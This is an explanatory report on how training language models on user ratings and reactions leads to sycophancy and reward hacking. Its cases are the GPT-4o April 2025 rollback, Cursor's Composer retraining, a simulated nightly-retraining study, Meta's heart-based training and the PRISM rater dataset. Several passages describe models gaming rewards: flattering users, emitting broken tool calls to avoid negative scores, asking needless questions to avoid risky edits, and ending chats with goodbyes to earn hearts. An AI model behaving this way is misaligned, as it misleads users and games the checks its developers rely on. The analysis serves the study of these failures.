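The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once user ratings have a weight above 0.375, even though the primary signal still counts for more. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher, but flattery becomes four times as common. The flattering reply can catch up even without a cut to the primary signal's weight. If the developer keeps that weight at 1 and adds user ratings with a weight of 0.6, the two replies tie. A signal's effect depends on both its weight and how much its scores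 for the two replies differ, so a signal with a small weight can still have a large effect.

OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In the invented example, suppose two changes each cut the candid reply's original three-point lead by two points. Either change alone leaves the candid reply one point ahead, but the two together put it one point behind.

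### What the checks before launch measured

Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a reply that praises a bad business plan would pass them.

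OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that became the April update was called HH. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off, and they describe it as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the launch, as the order of their narrative implies, the warning was more specific than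 OpenAI's account suggests. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the results from users were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because it used much the same evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in the test too, whether its replies have become more useful or only more pleasing.

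Such a test also measures immediate liking, because it ends before someone like the man with the café plan could regret following the advice. OpenAI has not published how long its test ran, but the company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Daily return covers a slightly longer period, but it does not distinguish a useful assistant from one that people have become attached to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more often. Even so, more frequent use is poor evidence that a product is good for its users.

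### How far the explanation holds up

Outsiders could see the flattery but not the training data, reward weights or internal test results. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT told him it had potential. OpenAI called its causal explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the combined changes may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler cause, reporting that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports OpenAI's account, but it also comes from inside the company. Training the same update with and without the user ratings and comparing the two models would be a stronger test, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes one.

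GG complicates the explanation. OpenAI says that the April update "introduced" the signal based on user ratings. If so, that signal cannot explain why the March version was also sycophantic. But in an earlier note, OpenAI mentions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, without suggesting that the practice was new. It is therefore unclear whether the April update was the first to use such ratings or used them in a new way.

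*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, provides some public evidence on whether people reward agreement. It used an AI grader to score how far replies agreed with users in three collections of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs, because its users write their own prompts and vote on the replies. There, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap between more and less agreeable was therefore 8.6 percentage points, compared with 10.6 and 1.5 in the other two collections.

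These preferences are weak, and they were often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. But in Chatbot Arena the gap rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where a model should disagree. The newsletter Interconnects suggested after the rollback that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the collections differ in too many other ways to test it.

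Training can amplify a weak preference. When two replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Suppose a reward model learns that preference and the starting model produces both kinds of reply equally often. With $\beta=0.25$, the best policy gives the agreeable reply 81% of the time, because the odds of 1.43 to 1 are raised to the power $1/\beta=4$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process formally. It also considers best-of-$N$ selection, in which a program draws $N$ replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ selects replies with more extreme scores, so any flaw in the reward has more influence on which reply is kept.

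OpenAI was less sure about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test, in which they gave 14 models messages designed to attract undeserved agreement. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one from a different persona, whereas long analytical text without personal content lowered it slightly. The personas were synthetic and the test did not use ChatGPT's own memory system, so it shows only that memory could have contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025.

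### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good;
- improve its A/B tests, take hands-on testing more seriously and let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" test;
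- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations;
- give users more control over the model's personality, and look for ways to include broader, democratic feedback.

OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests with GPT-5 in August 2025. It graded replies to conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal in training. On the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Unlike the April test, these A/B tests measured sycophancy directly.

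Since the score was part of the training, it may have improved more than the behaviour it measures. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a real short-term improvement but warns that this kind of training may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice. The drop in real traffic makes it less likely that the model had only learned the fixed test set, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it in real traffic too.

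OpenAI's later tests covered related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. By the release of GPT-5.1, it had added emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) repeats them. These tests are better suited than fixed prompts to detecting harm that develops gradually. But neither card gives a sycophancy score, so readers cannot compare those models with the 2025 figures. A model could also pass a test for emotional reliance and still praise bad business plans.

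*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played users who were drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or explored pseudoscience, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The difference is in the same direction as OpenAI's figures, though the graders agreed only moderately and the conversations were deliberately difficult. GPT-5 came out months after the rollback, so the comparison doesn't show how the withdrawn April version would have scored.

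The same experiment shows why outside checks are hard to repeat. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software, because it is cheaper than typing into the website. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 did slightly better. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. An outside result may therefore stop applying without announcement, which is another reason OpenAI's promise to publicise small updates matters.

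User preference can rise along with sycophancy at other companies too. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that users chose xAI's model over its predecessor in 64.78% of comparisons during a two-week unannounced release. The preference test alone would not have alerted xAI to the sycophancy.

OpenAI has published much less about how it changed its use of ratings. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It gives no new weights, no follow-up period and no description of how the company would measure long-term satisfaction. The post also says that the company still pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the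 safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Replacing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with automatic graders would not necessarily remove the pressure towards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI grader favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model, without user ratings, against grading rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. The effect was modest, and inappropriate agreement also shifted in both directions when the values were chosen at random.

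GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on how often people prefer its responses, when they switch models themselves, and measured correctness.

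## Continuous retraining on users' reactions: a coding assistant and a year-long simulation

OpenAI released its March and April 2025 versions of GPT-4o about a month apart. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, releases new versions of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Cursor records how users respond to the current version and retrains the model on those responses to produce the next one.

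### The five-hour cycle

Developers mostly train coding agents on simulated tasks, because a program can closely imitate the computer that runs an agent's commands. The person directing the agent is much harder to imitate, and simulated users introduce errors that training on real sessions avoids. Cursor had already trained on real sessions with Tab, a model that suggests code as people type. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company trained it on which suggestions people accepted or rejected.

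For Composer, the cycle has four steps:

1. The current version works for users, and Cursor's software turns their responses into reward signals. One cycle draws on billions of tokens of interaction.
2. A training program uses these signals to adjust all of the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, so that staff can see whether it has become worse in some unexpected way.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

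One of the tests is CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and has a much shorter description. These tests don't depend on what users liked, so they can stop a version that users like but that codes badly. They are less likely to catch a gradual change in how the agent deals with people.

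The speed matters because it keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose users often undo edits that touch too many files, and training responds by making Composer's edits smaller. If training continues on data from the old version, those data will still contain sprawling edits with low scores, so training will keep shrinking edits even after they are about the right size. Fresh data would show that some edits had become too small to finish the job. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with on-policy data, they find the signal noisy and need large batches to make progress.

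They report three results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These figures come from the company itself, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or the rates before training, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the two smaller changes are. An edit that stays in the code is probably better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to keep working with it, although a faulty edit can also stay because nobody has noticed the bug.

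Another weakness of the rate of kept edits is that an agent can raise it by attempting less. Suppose that out of 100 edits, 60 are easy and users keep 90% of them, while 40 are hard and users keep half. Users then keep 74% overall. If the agent stops attempting half of the hard edits, the rate rises to 80%, but users keep only 64 edits instead of 74. Something similar happened during Composer's training.

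### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer works partly through tool calls, which are instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward.

Invented scores show the incentive. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and the chance of success is $p$. An honest attempt is then worth

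$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

on average. With a 20% chance of success, that is −0.6. A discarded example counts for nothing, so a broken call beats an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below one half. Discarded data cannot reinforce anything directly, but each punished failure makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely and leaves more probability for everything else. Broken calls probably spread this way, since no example ever counted against them. Cursor's repair was to include them as negative examples. If a broken call also costs 1 point, an attempt with any chance of success is worth more.

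Clarifying questions caused a similar problem that was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write, so it learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function kept this incentive from ever reversing, so the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised, but they do not give the new formula.

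A blanket penalty like the one for broken calls would not have worked here, because a good assistant should sometimes ask. With the invented scores, deducting 0.2 points per question would make Composer attempt any edit with more than a 40% chance of success and ask about the rest. A larger deduction would lead to more reckless edits, and a smaller one to more needless questions. The right deduction depends on how harmful an interruption is to the user compared with a bad edit, which probably differs between users.

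Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can have a flaw. They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will complain, which makes each attempted hack a bug report. This is plausible for broken calls and missing edits, which obstruct the user, but less convincing for feedback gaming, where the user is satisfied. Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks occurred because it did not.

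Training in simulation can also produce such habits. While training Composer 2 this way, Cursor's researchers saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal, and they added rewards to correct this. In live training, though, customers encounter a bad habit before the staff have fixed it.

### Nightly retraining without repairs

Cursor's staff watched the model and changed the reward when something went wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a single-author preprint dated November 2026, simulated training with nobody watching the model or changing the reward. It used two language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone and learn there from its owner.

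Each day, the model attempted 30 new tasks. Each night, a program fine-tuned a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The next day's model started from the result. This is simpler than RLHF with a reward model, because the judge only decides which attempts the model should imitate. Kongsilp ran 127 such simulations. Six lasted a simulated year, and most of the others two weeks.

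In the main experiments, the smaller model had to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on a daily exam of 50 tasks that never appeared in training started at about 13 out of 100. The table compares the judges after 14 days, with five runs for each except self-judgment, which has four.

| Judge | Evidence the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
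| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user gave, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The model's own record of its attempt | 27.0 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | The same record and what the user said | 23.1 |
| None (no training) | – | 14.2 |

No deployed system has the true outcome for every task, so the top row is an upper limit. The stated verdict is also idealized, because a real system has to interpret what people write. The stated verdict produced at most seven lessons per run, none of them from a failed purchase, yet three of the five runs reached scores between 54 and 61. The other two stayed near the starting level.

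The models that judged themselves improved at first, averaging 55 on day 7 (45 with the user's words), then lost much of the gain. Kongsilp followed five runs with the user's words for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at the starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run trained on true outcomes ended the year at 61. Three other adapter designs, two of them meant to protect earlier learning, also failed to prevent the decline.

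These scores measure a narrow skill. Before training, the model usually ran out of steps before buying anything, completing a purchase on only 19% of exam tasks. Two weeks of training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a run "collapsed", the model had stopped buying. The experiment shows how easily retraining can establish or destroy a simple routine, and its results may not carry over to subtler skills.

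### Polite reactions to failure

Using a judge separate from the model in training avoids self-assessment. Kongsilp trained a second small model to interpret users' reactions, then froze it so the nightly training could not alter it. Its inputs were the user's request, what the user did next and what the user said, but not what the shopping model had done. It could accept the attempt, reject it or abstain.

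The first version learned from 39,775 real reactions that *WildReward* (2026) had collected and labelled. It did fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome, averaging 39.7 on day 14. But when Kongsilp gave it a warm message thanking the assistant for trying and saying the user would look elsewhere, it treated the message as full praise.

Kongsilp trained the second version on a wider range of reactions and tested it with more realistic simulated users, some of whom gave up politely. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. In three of the five runs, the model learned from between one and three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between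 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

The collapse probably sustained itself. A model that imitates an attempt that ended without a purchase becomes less likely to buy anything the next day. In this simulation, about half of the users who got nothing gave up, often with thanks, so more failures led to more misread thanks. In the three collapsed runs, 96–100% of the attempts the model learned from had failed.

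The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by the runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after a single polite give-up on the first night.

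Part of this improvement may be specific to the test, because Kongsilp wrote the simulated users and designed the third version after seeing the second fail with them. The third version's labelling guide included an example almost identical to a reaction that had caused a collapse. The next experiment used a customer that Kongsilp had not designed.

### Customers who could not see the result

In τ²-bench, a test of customer service, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database while another AI model plays the customer, who sees the conversation but not the database. In three runs for each model size, the agent learned for 30 days from airline and retail customers, using the third version of the reader. In three more runs for each size, it learned from the benchmark's own check of the database.

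Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, customers sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done properly. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and then replied that everything was perfect, although the agent had not completed the task. The reader interpreted the reply correctly. A better reader could not have helped because, as in the theory of partial observability, nothing in the customer's words showed that the task had failed.

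How often the model succeeds also affects the quality of its lessons. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $a$ the chance that the reader accepts a success and $b$ the chance that it accepts a failure. The share of lessons that come from successes is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. Despite this seemingly good separation, 52% of the accepted tasks would be failures if the agent completed only one task in ten, compared with 11% if it completed half. A weak model therefore learns from a larger share of failures, and if this weakens it further, that share will grow.

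The problem was different in the airline tasks, where the reader accepted 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of completed ones. In some of these tasks the correct action is to refuse the customer's request, which may explain why customers were more often pleased after a failure.

The larger model's average score across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from customers' reactions, and to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The contrast was clearest on airline tasks, where all three runs trained on true successes ended at 35% and those trained on reactions averaged 2%. The smaller model changed little on the tasks it practised. Kongsilp had no untrained comparison for this experiment.

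The decline under true outcomes matters because none of those lessons was wrong. About three quarters of them came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded more often. The larger model improved on airline tasks but became much worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised. Learning only from successes may therefore make a model narrower, but this is uncertain because the exams were small and there were few runs.

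### Clean lessons that faded

Kongsilp extended the WebShop runs with the third reader to 60 days. The four runs that had not collapsed fell from scores of 36–44 on day 30 to 9–22 on day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. By then they did no better than models that judged themselves. The runs trained on true outcomes stayed at about 62.

The cautious reader had accepted only about two lessons a day, whereas the true outcome supplied about 20. Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline and notes that an earlier set of runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons. One possible cause is the nightly replay of recent examples, which held about 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, each lesson stayed in the replay for two or three nights, but at two a day it stayed for more than 20 nights. The model may have trained on the same few purchases until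 it handled others badly. Kongsilp proposes giving a model two true successes a day to test whether scarcity alone can cause the decline.

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be an exactly reversed ranking). Without the runs trained on true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. Kongsilp calls this result partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can supply only failures to learn from. Among the self-judging runs alone, the relationship was weak.

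The first night gives better evidence, because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 two-week runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one of them never learned anything. Each run had at most six lessons on its first night, so a single bad lesson had a lot of influence.

Unlike this simulation, Cursor's production system draws on billions of tokens for each update, so one misread message has little effect, and its tests can block a worse version. Larger models may also judge their own work better. But a large batch does not correct an error that most customers share, such as thanking an agent for work they cannot check.

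### How noisy real reactions are

Users in real conversations give explicit feedback less often than these simulations might suggest. *WildReward* examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. About 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Most of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

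In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. They counted rephrased requests and demands for missing information as negative feedback, and they looked at far fewer conversations. The two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the amount of feedback in a log depends heavily on what the researcher counts.

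Automatic readers also make many mistakes. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in whole conversations, the model found 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback. Kongsilp's much larger teacher model, which labelled reactions for the later readers, mistook half of the sarcastic messages and half of the politely unhappy ones for approval, even though it had written them.

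Users' reactions can be a poor guide to quality even when they are interpreted correctly. *WildReward* found users complaining when a model had rightly refused a sensitive request. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Training on such praise would reward the model for answering those requests.

### Training on hearts at Meta

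Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on users' reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users could leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with this reward and rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The table shows the results for different weights on the heart reward.

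| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts, and both increases in hearts were statistically significant. But a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000, so more than 99.8% of replies still got no heart. The training labels did not distinguish replies that users disliked from replies they didn't bother to mark.

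The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user had finished. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they did not test this.

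How noisy this signal is depends on what it is meant to measure. The reward model predicted hearts very well. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta then observed. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counter it. More data would mostly make the predictions a more precise measure of warmth. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have had the same weakness, but OpenAI has not published comparable figures.

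### Learning from what users ask for or change

A heart or a complaint gives a model little information about what to change. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on positive and negative reactions with KTO, the method Williams and colleagues used with simulated users, and got mixed results. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised replies using the user's complaint, and trained the same models to imitate the rewrites. These models mostly did better on a test of short questions, but worse on longer, more detailed ones, than models trained on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. Liu and colleagues suspect that learning to guess at unstated wishes made the models follow explicit instructions less closely.

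Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, report a more hopeful result. Their method does not classify reactions as positive or negative. It asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its reply if it had known the user's next message. For the $i$-th word or word fragment $y_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

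Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of a word in the explanation from 80% to 20%, that word's signal is $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. An unrelated message should change the probabilities very little, so the model would learn little from it.

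Training this way on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test from 83.9% to 85.0% without lowering any other reported score. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on one test but became slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. The researchers used old logs from other models, so the results do not show whether the method would stay stable if each version's users supplied the training data for the next.

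A model can also learn too much from one person's request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each message into corrections that any good answer would need, optional preferences, and parts the model should not learn from. If a user points out a factual error, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem, only the factual correction changes the model's default behaviour. A second adapter learns when an analogy would suit the task, and the request for a poem has no effect.

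Some systems learn from what people do with the output instead of what they say about it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that programmers had left in place when they moved on. Their software tracks the text before and after the gap that the model tried to fill, and treats whatever ends up between them as the correct answer. Another AI model then trims this to the length of a useful suggestion. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, again a company's own figure.

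Dong and colleagues also found raw usage logs too noisy to train on directly, but finished code at least shows what the model should have written. The code doesn't contain polite thanks, and a programmer usually has a reason to correct it. The method still depends on programmers noticing mistakes. If they accept a suggestion with a hidden bug, the bug stays in the final code and the model may later train on its own mistake.

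Many chatbot conversations produce no finished work to compare with the reply. In Meta's test, heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already left the most hearts. A model trained on those hearts learns mainly from people who use the chatbot in these ways and choose to react, and much less from people who read an answer and leave.

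## Who rates and what they are shown: the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets

Meta's heart reactions came from users who chose to leave them. A developer who pays for ratings can choose the raters, their instructions, and the replies they compare.

### Early raters of language models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture and values the method carries, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About 53% described themselves as Southeast Asian and 32% as White. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters were under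 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, each person counts for about five percentage points, and the contractors who did not answer may have been different.

OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group. It selected applicants partly for their agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on ranking replies and on flagging sensitive content. It also asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. This screening probably excluded careless workers, but it would also have excluded careful people whose values differed from the researchers'. The ratings may therefore have varied less than the contractors' nationalities suggest.

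The contractors also followed written instructions, which changed during the project. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating replies for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could therefore rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

Other developers published similar demographic tables. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, 62% of the 21 raters who answered a survey were women, and raters were more likely to be White and American. Among the crowdworkers who labelled replies for safety in Google's *LaMDA* (2022), 41% were White, 27% were Black and 77% had a college degree. These tables describe the raters as a group, so readers cannot use them to check whether, for example, older and younger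 raters preferred different replies.

### PRISM: ratings with a person attached

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research site Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that no single country would dominate its region. The full sample still leaned White, Western and educated. PRISM-X later trained models on the PRISM ratings.

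Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how an AI model should behave. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores for these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, and those scores averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

Each participant then held six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, mostly in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants had no guideline on what counted as a good reply. They rated 68,371 replies across 8,011 conversations.

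### How much the choice of raters mattered

People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the chance of choosing each one. After they allowed for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region.

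These estimates concern what people asked, not which replies they liked. In a separate analysis of the ratings, longer replies and replies that ended with a question scored higher, and refusals scored lower. Together, style features like these explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The rest could come from the content, the topic, the model, the person or noise, and the analysis does not show how much of it demographics would explain. People with the same background can also want different things. One cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants, so people with different backgrounds can ask the same question. Even when the question was the same, individuals preferred different replies.

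Model rankings varied with who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B, an open model, did well on controversial topics but not in open-ended conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. The regional shifts given here are the largest in each comparison, and random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about the order of the top ten models, so some of the regional differences may be noise.

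Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if one group chose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative samples, and groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people or only of people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other people.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less on average. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that were worse for the whole population than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 White people tended to choose models that were better for the whole population than the representative groups' choices, but worse for non-White people.

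For example, suppose that 80% of people rate model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while the other 20% rate X at 50 and Y at 62. X has the higher overall average, 66 against 65.2. A panel drawn only from the majority will reliably choose X, while a mixed panel will sometimes include enough minority members to choose Y. Choosing Y lowers the overall average by 0.8 points but raises the minority's average by 12. A developer who checks only the overall average would conclude that the less varied panel was better.

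Even the most successful model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three random rivals, compared with 25% if all four were equally popular. The simulation also covered only the choice among finished models, whereas RLHF uses ratings to change a model. What the model can learn from those ratings depends on the replies that raters see.

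### Why varied raters are not enough

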